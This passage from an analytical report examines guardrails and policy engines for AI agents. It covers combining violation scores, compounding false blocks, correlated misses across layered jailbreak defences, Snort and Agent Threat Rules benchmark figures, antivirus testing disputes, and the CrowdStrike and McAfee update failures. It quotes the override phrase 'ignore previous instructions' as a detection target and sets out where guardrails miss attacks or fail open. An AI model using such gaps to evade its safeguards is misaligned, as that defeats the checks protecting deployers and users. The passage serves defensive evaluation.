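Some rules, which Joshi and colleagues call obligations, state what must happen after an action. In one of their examples, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The researchers point out that Rego and Cedar have no built-in way to express obligations, although a Rego author can imitate one with a separate rule that checks whether the notification took place.

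A dispensation releases the agent from an obligation. For example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. If it has approval, it must file a report with the US financial crimes agency within 15 days, unless the law exempts the other party to the payment. That exemption is a dispensation from the duty to report, and the payment still needs approval. A deployer who recorded both the approval and the exemption as "exceptions" might let an exempt customer's payment go through without approval.

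Joshi and colleagues' system resolves conflicts with explicit priority rules. In one example, a company bans exporting regulated data but permits it for an agent with a credential from a compliance authority that the policy names. Another rule gives the permission priority over the ban, and a higher authority can control changes to that rule. A Rego programmer could write the credential check into the ban, so the researchers' claim that simpler engines can't express this policy seems too strong. The advantage of a separate priority rule is that an auditor can find it without working through the code.

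The prototype cannot make an agent fulfil an obligation. It adds the obligation to the tool's result for the agent to act on, and alerts someone if the deadline passes. It would be safer for the host program to send something as simple as a notification itself.

### Combining scores

Some engines return a score for each policy instead of a verdict, so they need a way to combine scores. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", propose a formula. Each policy j produces π_j, the probability that the agent's next action would violate that policy, given the steps it has already taken. The combined score is:

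v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

Each term 1 − π_j is the chance that the action complies with one policy. Multiplying all the terms together (∏) gives the chance that it complies with every policy. Subtracting this from 1 gives v, the chance that it violates at least one.

Suppose ten policies each give a probability of 0.05. 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60, so v is about 0.40. If the engine requires human approval whenever v exceeds 0.3, it will interrupt the agent even though each policy gave a probability of only 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and warn that a large set of policies could block actions that none of them would block alone.

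Multiplying the terms is correct only if the violations are independent, an assumption that Kaptein and colleagues do not state. The true probability is still 0.05 if all ten policies cover the same leak of customer data and an action violates either all of them or none, but it is 0.50 if an action can never violate more than one. A vendor that split one rule into ten near-copies would raise the score without adding evidence.

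The formula also requires its inputs to be real probabilities. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing an engine along these lines. The engine currently treats its scores as measures of seriousness because Kyvvu lacks the data to calibrate them as probabilities. If ten minor concerns each score 0.05 for seriousness, the formula gives about 0.40, but that doesn't mean there is a 40 per cent chance of a violation.

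Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to return only 0 or 1. In that case the formula is the same as deny-overrides, since a single 1 makes v equal to 1. A deployer can't add an exception as a separate policy, because no policy can lower a score that another has raised. The exception has to go inside the vendor's policy or into the decision about how to respond to v.

### Several guardrails on a long task

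Wrong blocks accumulate across guardrails and across the steps of a task. Suppose a company puts three guardrails in front of an agent, and each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless steps, independently of the others and of earlier steps. A harmless 50-step task must then pass 150 checks. The probability of passing them all is 0.99^150, or about 22 per cent, so the guardrails wrongly block about 78 per cent of such tasks at least once.

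Real errors overlap, which lowers this figure. If all three guardrails wrongly block exactly the same steps, they stop just under 40 per cent of tasks, the same as one guardrail would. Errors can also cluster by task. If each guardrail wrongly blocks every step in 1 per cent of tasks, three independent guardrails stop only about 3 per cent of tasks. But people who need those tasks done can't get the agent to do them, however often they retry.

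*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how much errors overlap among seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Tested separately, the seven refused 60 per cent of harmless prompts between them. It would have been 81 per cent if their errors had been independent and 39 per cent if they had overlapped completely. When the researchers ran all seven as one system, it refused 83 per cent, because the defences interfered with one another. A deployer therefore can't estimate the combined rate of wrong blocks from each vendor's own figures.

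An attack succeeds only if every guardrail misses it, so combining guardrails helps less when they tend to miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four language models on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two of the models each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.1 per cent if their errors had been independent. The pattern-matching rules missed more on their own, at 13.4 per cent, but the rules and one of those models both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

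Using models from different companies made little difference in Yang's tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate, so using better models may not prevent shared errors. Adding more rules may not help either. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that any combination of three models had missed.

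These results come from fixed test cases, without attackers who adapted to the guardrails. In one set of cases that the rules were not written for, mostly about cloud services and infrastructure, the rules also missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions, which is far too many even if the errors are independent.

Yang's results also depend on whether requests for human review, the equivalent of "escalate" in ACS, count as catches. One model returned such a request in 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those requests counted and 9.8 per cent if they did not. The second figure is the right one for comparing guardrails if a company has nobody available to answer the requests.

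## How rules are tested and who does the testing

Yang's miss rates come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases labelled harmful or harmless. Rule authors also test a new rule on a few examples of what it should and shouldn't match, and customers test it by counting what it flags in live traffic.

Testing a rule on its author's examples shows whether it does what the author intended. This exposes slips such as a mistyped pattern, but doesn't show how the rule handles attacks the author never imagined or harmless programs that look hostile. A benchmark can measure recall because its examples are labeled, but the result depends on which attacks it contains. Live traffic shows how many false positives a customer will have to deal with, but it can't give a reliable figure for recall because nobody has a list of the attacks that got through.

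### Twelve Snort rulesets and 1,143 attacks

Researchers compared 12 Snort rulesets in a test range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The rulesets dated from 2011 to 2019 and came from Emerging Threats and from Sourcefire's Vulnerability Research Team, now called Talos. The researchers used 267 attack programs from Metasploit, a public toolkit for security testers. They varied the software each program targeted and the code it tried to run, which produced 1,143 attempts. An attempt counted as detected if Snort raised a highest-priority alert.

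With only the default rules on, the Emerging Threats rulesets detected 39 per cent of attack attempts on average and the Sourcefire rulesets 31 per cent. With every rule on, they detected 87 and 74 per cent. Much of that increase came from rules that flag anything odd, such as web traffic to an unusual port. On 544 recordings of harmless traffic, the rulesets raised 255 per cent more alerts with every rule on than with only the default rules. Rulesets that detected more attacks also tended to raise more false alarms.

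The eight-point gap between the defaults is weak evidence that Emerging Threats wrote better rules. Its alerts were less specific. The same alert appeared 89 times on average, compared with 37 for Sourcefire, so an analyst would learn less from each one. Some of its rules also matched features of the test instead of the attack. One matched random strings that Metasploit generates. With every rule on, Emerging Threats flagged all the web browser attacks because of how the test browser identified itself.

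The scores also depended on how many versions of each attack the benchmark included. Of the 1,143 attempts, 172 targeted a single Windows flaw from 2008, and the default Emerging Threats rules that named this flaw detected only two of those 172.

A ruleset's score can rise or fall from year to year. In another experiment, researchers ran traffic recordings from 2017 and 2018 through about 70 sets of Snort and Suricata rules released between 2017 and 2020. On the 2017 recording, Snort's recall fell by more than 5 per cent with the 2018 rules, then rose by more than 19 per cent between the 2019 and 2020 rules. The researchers traced most of these changes to five rules. The recordings' creators had also labelled all remote desktop traffic harmless, although many organisations would want an alert about it. The benchmark therefore penalised rules that those organisations would consider correct.

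### What makes a rule quiet

*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) uses live traffic to investigate which features of a rule prevent needless alerts. A commercial security operations centre (SOC) provided 390 days of records from two clients, a large educational institution and a medium-sized IT company. The data covered about 290,000 rule versions, 30 million alerts and 42 incidents. The SOC counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so most alerts about failed attacks counted as noise.

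The researchers first read 54 noisy rules and worked out how the rule writers could have improved them. One rule raised an alert whenever someone requested the administrator page of ColdFusion, Adobe's software for running websites. Most of its false positives involved servers that didn't run ColdFusion. The researchers added a second rule that checks the server's reply, so that an alert appears only if the server grants access. Another noisy rule flagged any program that identified itself as the Go programming language's standard web client, as both legitimate software and some malware do.

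The researchers drew six design principles from such cases, and two experienced rule writers at the SOC reviewed the principles. The researchers then labelled 182 rules by hand, sorted them into six groups of rules for similar threats, and used regression to estimate how each principle affected the number of unnecessary alerts a day.

| Design choice | Estimated effect on unnecessary alerts |
|---|---|
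| Match the malicious act itself, not something that often accompanies it | 78% fewer in the one group where the researchers could test it |
| Raise an alert only if the attack succeeds | 36% fewer among rules for Log4j, a 2021 flaw in logging software; also fewer in two other groups |
| Limit repeated alerts | 99% fewer among the Log4j rules |
| Add exceptions for known harmless cases | No significant effect |
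| Match a broader pattern, to catch variants | More alerts in three groups |
| Match the pattern wherever it appears in the traffic | No significant effect |

The Log4j group contained only nine rules, so its large effects are uncertain. The result for exceptions is also inconclusive, because only eight of the 182 rules had any and rule writers may add them mainly to rules that already produce many false alarms. The finding that broader patterns produce more false alarms is more convincing, because it agrees with the comparison of Snort rulesets, where wider detection had the same effect.

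Two of these improvements don't work for a guardrail that blocks actions. Limiting repeated alerts saves an analyst's time, but if a guardrail wrongly blocks a hundred similar emails, none of them are sent, however many alerts the analyst sees. A guardrail also can't wait to see whether an attack succeeds, because it has to stop the attack before then. That leaves rule writers with more direct evidence and better exceptions, which usually require knowing more about the agent's work.

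As a practical test, one of the SOC's analysts rewrote some of its noisiest rules. On a public set of recordings from 2017, the new versions still detected every successful attack. The SOC then ran the old and new versions on live traffic for 27 days, and the new ones raised 98 per cent fewer alerts, a drop of 167,245. The live trial counted only alerts, so the evidence that the rewritten rules still catch attacks comes from the 2017 recordings.

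Teuwen and colleagues also found that a rule's age was a poor guide to its value. Seven of the 42 incidents triggered rules no more than a week old, and in four of those seven no other rule raised an alert. Ten incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One such rule, last changed in 2014, was written to detect the Zeus malware but caught a different infection that behaved similarly. A customer who removed every rule that looked obsolete would have missed some real attacks.

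The SOC told the researchers that, judging from its contact with clients, it had missed no incidents. That is weak evidence, because a client may not know about an intrusion either. The study covered one SOC, and part of its funding came from the Dutch Research Council, which doesn't sell rules.

### Agent Threat Rules at 98 per cent and at zero

No comparable study of live traffic exists for Agent Threat Rules (ATR), but the project publishes its results on many benchmarks. Socket reproduces these figures, which date from 23 May 2026:

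| Benchmark | Attacks or test cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's collection of attempts to elicit harmful answers | 4,957 | 99.1% |
| garak, jailbreaks collected from real use | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% |
| garak, all 23 families of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% |
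| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% |

The ATR project publishes two accurate scores, 98.0 and 38.5 per cent, on garak, NVIDIA's tool for finding weaknesses in language models. It promotes the higher one. Its package description advertises an earlier figure, "97.1% recall on NVIDIA garak", without mentioning that this covers only one collection of jailbreaks, so a buyer who saw only that line would expect far too much of ATR.

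Lin told Help Net Security that these rules had all passed their own tests. Each rule needs only a few examples, and its author usually chooses them, so a rule for "ignore previous instructions" can pass and still miss every attack that words the idea differently. Unless the project's internal self-test includes more than the rules' own examples, Lin's claim may be slightly too generous, because that test shows a recall of 89.4 per cent on 341 samples.

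The project's documentation gives a good reason for some of the low scores. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. ATR's text patterns are meant to detect attempts to hijack a model, and a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions doesn't contain one.

This explanation is incomplete. The documentation describes the zeros on PromptBench and PromptInject as a coverage gap, because those benchmarks contain reworded attacks that text patterns can't match. The 99.1 per cent on Anthropic's collection is also puzzling, since many of its conversations are ordinary requests for harmful content. ATR's developers may have seen those examples when writing the rules, which would make the score a poor guide to new attacks.

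The precision figures are even easier to misread. ATR lists 100 per cent precision for most of these benchmarks, including the two on which it detected nothing. Most of the benchmarks contain only attacks, so the rules had nothing harmless to flag. According to the documentation, the false positive rate is undefined in such cases, and the project records it as zero.

A scan of 96,096 published agent skills comes closer to ordinary use. ATR flagged 1.35 per cent of them, and the project confirmed that 57.7 per cent of the flagged skills were malware, though some of the others may also have been malicious. Nobody labelled the skills that ATR passed, so the scan does not measure recall.

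### An illustrative day with a million tool calls

The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of blocked calls that are harmless. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a hypothetical guardrail blocks 66 per cent of the malicious calls and 0.24 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it would block 66 malicious calls and about 2,400 harmless ones.

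- malicious calls caught: 0.66 × 100 = 66
- harmless calls blocked: 0.0024 × 999,900 ≈ 2,400
- precision: 66 ÷ (66 + 2,400) ≈ 2.7 per cent

The guardrail would make about 36 wrong blocks for every attack it caught. The same guardrail would have a precision of 99.6 per cent on a benchmark in which half the calls were malicious. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but the company's real traffic has ten thousand harmless calls for every malicious one.

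At least half of the guardrail's blocks will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one harmless call in 15,000. A small benchmark can't show that a guardrail is this accurate. If it makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen harmless calls, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.6 per cent, but a rate near that limit would still mean about 6,000 wrong blocks a day. To establish a rate of one in 15,000 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 45,000 harmless calls without a mistake. Few outside testers have that many realistic examples, but a deployer can collect them in an hour by having the guardrail record its verdicts without blocking anything.

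### Antivirus laboratories and the dispute over testing

Antivirus customers can't easily run such tests, so they have long relied on outside laboratories. AV-TEST in Germany scores products for protection, speed and usability, and counts false alarms under usability. AV-Comparatives publishes separate tests of false alarms and lowers the award of a product that raises too many. Otherwise, a product could win a detection test by flagging nearly everything. Kaspersky's complaint about cheap tests showed that a laboratory's scoring also influences the rules vendors write.

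Vendors and laboratories set up the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008 and later agreed on a voluntary standard for running tests. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out what the two sides must tell each other. Under AMTSO's process, a laboratory first writes a plan with its methods and dates and notifies every vendor whose product it will test. AMTSO publishes the notice and usually the plan, and vendors can point out problems before testing starts. They can comment again afterwards, and AMTSO publishes their comments along with its decision on whether the test met the standard, but it doesn't endorse the results.

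The testing firm NSS Labs thought this arrangement was seriously flawed. In 2017 it gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike called the test faulty and incomplete and asked a court to block the report, but SearchSecurity reports that the judge refused and NSS Labs published it. In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. According to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, it alleged that vendors had conspired to boycott it and had used licence terms to stop it from buying products for public tests. It also argued that advance notice under the AMTSO standard gave vendors an unfair chance to prepare for tests.

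In a reply quoted in SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*, CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play testing organization" that got hold of products by fraud. The companies settled in May 2019. NSS Labs retracted its CrowdStrike results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised. This somewhat supports the vendors' argument that they should be able to check a test for errors, although the apology was part of a settlement whose terms were confidential.

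A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claims that August. According to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, the court noted that the standard was voluntary and NSS Labs could refuse to follow it. Vendors outnumbered testers in AMTSO, but the court did not regard that as coercion. The judge allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint, but NSS Labs dropped the case in December.

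The ruling settled little about whether vendors should have so much influence over tests. A voluntary standard can be lawful and still put pressure on laboratories if vendors cooperate only with those that follow it. NSS Labs also became less critical in public. In its 2019 test of similar products, it hid the names of low-scoring vendors, which customers probably needed most.

SearchSecurity reported in 2018 that NSS Labs had criticised CrowdStrike and many other vendors for licences that barred customers from testing products without the vendor's consent. Some of these companies, including CrowdStrike, also sell guardrails, so a deployer who wants to test one and share the results should read the licence before buying.

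### Who tests guardrails and who pays

Academic researchers have run some of the broadest guardrail tests. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 guardrails from companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. It drew over 1,000 rules, with help from GPT-4o, from more than 150 policies in eight fields, such as finance, education and cybersecurity. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it, producing more than 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful.

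The researchers scored each guardrail mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the guardrails. The last row shows the calculated score for an imaginary guardrail that flags everything, which would have 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision on an evenly balanced benchmark.

| Guardrail | Finance | EU AI Act | Code | Cybersecurity |
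|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 67.9 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 86.5 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 64.1 | 28.3 | 44.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 5.3 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

None of the 19 guardrails scored as high on code as one that flags everything would, and only Granite Guardian 3B did so on the EU AI Act. This is partly a weakness of F1, since nobody could use a guardrail that blocked every request. But a buyer can also learn very little from an F1 of 60 on a balanced benchmark, though it may sound respectable.

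The scores also cast doubt on one of the study's conclusions. Kang and colleagues report that the smallest Llama Guard 3 model had a higher average F1 than a version eight times its size, 48.5 compared with 42.3, and present this as evidence that a smaller model can moderate better. But in every field, the small model's recall was between 44 and 54 per cent and its scores imply a precision of about 50 per cent, which is almost the same as flipping a coin. The larger model missed more harmful examples in several fields, and did no better than chance on finance, law and the EU AI Act. But on social media and cybersecurity, its scores imply a precision of at least 80 per cent, so it could tell harmful examples from harmless ones in those fields.

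Like ATR, some products score low because they do a different job. Azure Content Safety's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which don't cover advice on insider trading. Its score of zero in finance is still useful to a bank that assumed "content safety" would cover financial misconduct.

Guardrails in the study were generally better at avoiding false positives than at catching violations. On social media content, average precision was 70 per cent and average recall was 48 per cent. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where harmful content is rarer. A newer version of a guardrail could also be worse in some categories. On rules for Instagram, Llama Guard's average F1 rose from 29 in the first version to 61 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 78 in the third version to 73 in the fourth. The study also found that most of the leading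 guardrails were vulnerable to inputs written to evade them.

Public bodies, including the US National Science Foundation, helped pay for the study, as did Virtue AI, a company that sells guardrails and employed two of the researchers. Virtue AI's product was not among the 19 tested, so the study could not give it a flattering score, but the company may benefit from evidence that its competitors perform badly. The researchers released their data, so others can check the results. They acknowledge that most of the policies came from Western institutions and global platforms, so the scores are weaker evidence of how guardrails would apply other countries' rules.

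Some vendors run benchmarks themselves. Superagent's *Frontier models miss 57% of threats in agent context* compares leading language models with brin, a product that checks packages, domains and contributors before an agent uses them. Superagent acknowledges that the benchmark measures what customers miss without brin, not what brin misses. A threat that both brin and the model overlooked would not appear in the results. The headline figure may show that brin has information the models lack, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many threats brin would catch.

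Commercial laboratories have started to test AI security products too. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows the AMTSO standard, and the laboratory says no vendor commissioned the test. Of the 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks and eight check whether a product blocks legitimate work. They cover an AI system's inputs, its outputs and the documents it retrieves, but have no separate category for tool calls. The laboratory notified vendors on 23 March 2026 and started testing 12 days later, according to AMTSO's entry for the test. Vendors therefore had some opportunity to correct the plan but little time to rewrite their products.

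In March 2026, a company using the NSS Labs name published a white paper on testing guardrails, with support from F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the white paper calls for independent validation. All three supporters sell guardrails, so they know a great deal about how the products work but also have an interest in tests that favor their own.

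AMTSO now also covers agents. Its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) is a first draft, dated 18 June, which AMTSO says its newest working group wrote "at speed over the last few months". It names 14 contributors. Three work for Gen Digital, the owner of Norton, and others come from F-Secure and from laboratories such as AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. Vendors' involvement should help keep the tests realistic, but it also gives vendors a say in how laboratories will judge their products.

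A laboratory can test attack rules for many customers at once, but it can't test permission rules without knowing what each agent may do. For the email agent, the deployer would have to supply test recipients, including some in the blind-copy field, and label each one as permitted or forbidden. The laboratory could then run the test, but if the deployer had forgotten that a supplier recently changed its domain, the rule and the test would contain the same mistake.

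## How rule updates are released, versioned and reversed

A permission rule can become wrong overnight when a supplier changes its domain, and a new kind of attack can leave a gap in a good set of attack rules. Someone then has to write a correction and get it to every engine that enforces the rule. A hasty release can do more damage than the attack it targets, but a slow one leaves customers exposed. At the security operations center that Teuwen and colleagues studied, a customer who held back every new rule for a week could have missed four of the 42 incidents.

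### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

The most costly example is an update that CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon product protects Windows computers with a program called a sensor, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software in the kernel can see everything on the machine and stop a malicious program before it does anything, but the whole machine can crash if that software fails.

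CrowdStrike sent its sensors both new software versions and rules for new threats. It released each software version first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The rules, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as configuration data, not code, were released faster. A program called the Content Validator checked them first, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers had no comparable control over when they arrived.

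CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these rules, in a file numbered 291, crashed the machines:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. CrowdStrike's tests put a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the engine never had to look for the missing value.
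3. In March and April, the company released four rules based on the template. They also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.
4. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator compared it with the definition, which promised 21 values, and passed it.
5. The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, the engine tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

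CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected machines that came online later, but those that had already crashed kept restarting or got stuck in recovery mode. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. They included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive reports losses of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to be back online.

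The new rule was incompatible with the engine, so CrowdStrike needed to run it in that engine before releasing it. Checking the rule against the template's definition would not have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike intended the rule to gather information about possible new attack techniques, not to block anything. Security teams often test a rule by letting it record matches without blocking them, but a rule can still crash the engine in that mode.

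CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, stopped the engine from reading past the end of the list, and wrote tests that put a specific value in every field. It also promised to test every new rule and to stage its rollouts, sending each update to a small group of machines first and widening the release only if nothing breaks. Two outside firms began reviewing the sensor's code. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 the company had introduced staged releases and a sensor that switches to a safe mode when it detects repeated crashes.

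Customers also gained more control. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy* lists settings for early or general release, a delay of up to 72 hours after general release, and a fixed version that does not update automatically. Customers can pause most categories of content, but not the one CrowdStrike calls "system critical". A hospital can now wait a day while other customers discover any faults. Waiting helps only if enough other customers install the update first, so CrowdStrike still needs test machines and early adopters whose computers resemble the hospital's.

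### McAfee's update of April 2010

McAfee had caused a similar failure 14 years earlier with an ordinary false positive. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company released virus definition file 5958. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) warned that the definitions identified svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows system file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. When McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe, the computer lost its network connection and restarted repeatedly.

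The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported that those hit by the update included the Kansas City police and about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island. A security expert told Dark Reading that a Swedish telephone company had lost the use of 17,000 machines. McAfee said the update affected less than 1 per cent of its business customers.

According to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, McAfee admitted that it had not tested Service Pack 3 with one version of its business antivirus product, and also blamed a recent change to its testing environment. Amrit Williams, who had helped develop McAfee's process for testing virus definitions, called the failure "completely unacceptable".

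McAfee soon replaced the file, but many customers couldn't install the replacement remotely. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, Bruneau (2010) explained that McAfee's central management tool, which had helped spread the bad definitions, could not undo them because the affected machines were no longer on the network. Staff had to start each computer in safe mode, copy a correction onto it and sometimes restore the missing Windows file. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that the company would cover some of these costs.

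A commenter on Bruneau's article had avoided the problem by sending new definitions to a group of evaluation machines first. Vendors can do the same on a larger scale. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to a random 1 per cent of machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have waited a little longer for a rule that only gathered information.

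### What Microsoft requires of security vendors

Microsoft now requires antivirus vendors in its Microsoft Virus Initiative, which helps them build products for Windows, to roll out updates in stages. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) states that new requirements took effect on 1 April 2025, and that vendors must meet them to keep the right to sign their antivirus drivers for Windows. This gives Microsoft considerable power over vendors whose products rely on kernel drivers, which need that signature.

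Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains that vendors must release updates gradually to successive groups of machines, known as deployment rings, and monitor the results. They must also test their incident response plans. Microsoft's David Weston told CRN that rings help to prevent "false assumptions" about location, hardware and other factors. McAfee made such an assumption when it left a common version of Windows out of its tests.

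Microsoft's announcement does not specify how large each ring must be, how long a vendor must wait between rings, or whether urgent signatures can move faster than software. A vendor could therefore use rings and still advance an update too quickly to notice a problem. *Microsoft AMDR*, the security vendor WatchGuard's account of how it complies, describes four channels: internal testing, a controlled trial, a small group that includes some customers, and general release. WatchGuard blocks any update that fails its tests from advancing and can pause a release already under way.

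Microsoft also staggers updates to its own antivirus product, Defender, and withdraws or replaces packages that cause trouble. It suggests that customers who set up their own rings put less valuable machines first. This limits the damage from a bad update, but the most valuable machines then get new protection last.

Microsoft is working with vendors to move security software out of the kernel, so that a fault would crash only the security product. CIO Dive reports that this could take years. Software outside the kernel may react too slowly to a short-lived malicious program, and malware can interfere with it more easily.

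Microsoft's signing requirement applies to vendors with antivirus drivers, so it doesn't cover a company that sells only a cloud guardrail for AI agents. A bad update to such a guardrail is also unlikely to crash anyone's computer. But if the update makes the guardrail too slow to answer, agents on Copilot Studio's default setting could work unprotected for days, with no visible fault, unless someone monitors the timeouts. Under Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, by contrast, a policy that fails to run would stop the agents' work, and people would notice quickly.

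Wrong blocks are harder than crashes to detect in a staged rollout. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and a new rule wrongly blocks one harmless call in 10,000. At full scale it would block about 100 harmless calls a day. If the company first enforces the rule on 1 per cent of its traffic, it will check about 417 calls in the first hour. The chance of even one wrong block in that hour is:

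1 − 0.9999^417 ≈ 4 per cent

After a full day, the chance of a wrong block is still only about 63 per cent, and an employee would have to recognise it as a mistake. If the company instead records the rule's matches across all its traffic without blocking anything, the rule will check about 41,700 calls in an hour and wrongly flag about four. A sensible order is therefore to run a new rule on a few machines to catch crashes, then record its matches across all traffic, and only then let it block. For an attack already under way, a company may have to skip the second step and accept some wrong blocks.

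### Agent Threat Rules and automatic updates

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) puts more emphasis on speed. According to its website, a language model analyses a new attack and drafts a rule, then the community reviews the draft and tests its precision. Once the project accepts the rule, "Every engine updates." The website contrasts this with standards that need committees and months of review.

At least one release went through a largely automatic process. The notes for version 2.0.17, which devops-actions published in April 2026, list a proposed change from this system, a "safety gate", an automatic merge and then publication, but no human reviewer. Someone may have reviewed the rules earlier.

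ATR can publish new rules within hours. An AI coding agent submitted tests at 06:07 UTC on 11 May 2026, and ATR had published two rules by 08:24, according to the project documentation on Socket. The rules cover flaws that Microsoft disclosed on 7 May in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building AI applications.

The rules matched only two of the four test cases, a result ATR's documentation discloses. Partial protection after two hours may still be better than full protection a week later, as long as users know it is partial. But two hours leaves little time to find out how a rule behaves on ordinary work.

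ATR's documentation also lists a weekly automatic sync that copies its rules into Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The project's fundraising page lists a similar arrangement for Cisco's Skill Scanner. Neither description makes clear whether an employee reviews each batch. If nobody does, a rule that a language model drafted and a program accepted could enter the toolkit before anyone has read it. Companies that use the toolkit may be running an older release, which would give them some time to react.

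Gen Digital rejected an arrangement of this kind for Sage, its security tool for people who write code with AI agents. In *threats*, Lin proposed a bridge that would convert ATR's rules to Sage's format. The bridge included a weekly job, off by default, that would put new rules in a separate file and open a draft for Gen's staff to review. No new rule would enter Sage's own ruleset until someone at Gen copied it there.

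Gen's reviewer liked the idea of the bridge but wanted the weekly job removed. The job would have given ATR's software package and another outside program permission to change Sage's code repository. An attacker who took over either could have bypassed the draft and changed Sage's rules directly. The reviewer also pointed out that the off switch was only one line in a file. Lin removed the job and kept the conversion program, which someone can run by hand before submitting the results for review.

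The reviewer also objected to three of the seven new rules in the proposal. One looked for phrases about "arbitrary" or "unvalidated" file paths, which are common in ordinary documentation and error messages. Lin had converted it and four other patterns from ATR's rule for a Semantic Kernel flaw, which one of the rules released on 11 May covers. Another of the three rules would have flagged anyone writing a shell script, a short program of system commands.

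ATR had reported no false positives for the original rules on 432 harmless samples. The reviewer suspected that those samples looked very different from Sage users' work. Lin agreed, dropped the three rules and added nine test cases for the other four. The review also showed that Gen had removed some of the rules it had earlier accepted from Lin, and that others would "likely ship in the next release". So an accepted rule had not necessarily reached Gen's customers.

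Gen's approach takes more staff time, and an urgent rule may have to wait for a reviewer. But the reviewer found problems that ATR's tests had missed, because they knew what Sage's users normally did.

### Reproducing a past verdict

Frequent updates also make it harder to investigate an old decision. Suppose a company wants to know why a guardrail blocked the email with the suspicious blind-copy address last month. Running the same email through today's guardrail may give a different answer. To reproduce the verdict, the company needs a record of everything that contributed to it:

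| Part of the record | What to keep for the email | How a later change could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The planned call and all the context the guardrail received | A shortened conversation could hide the user's permission |
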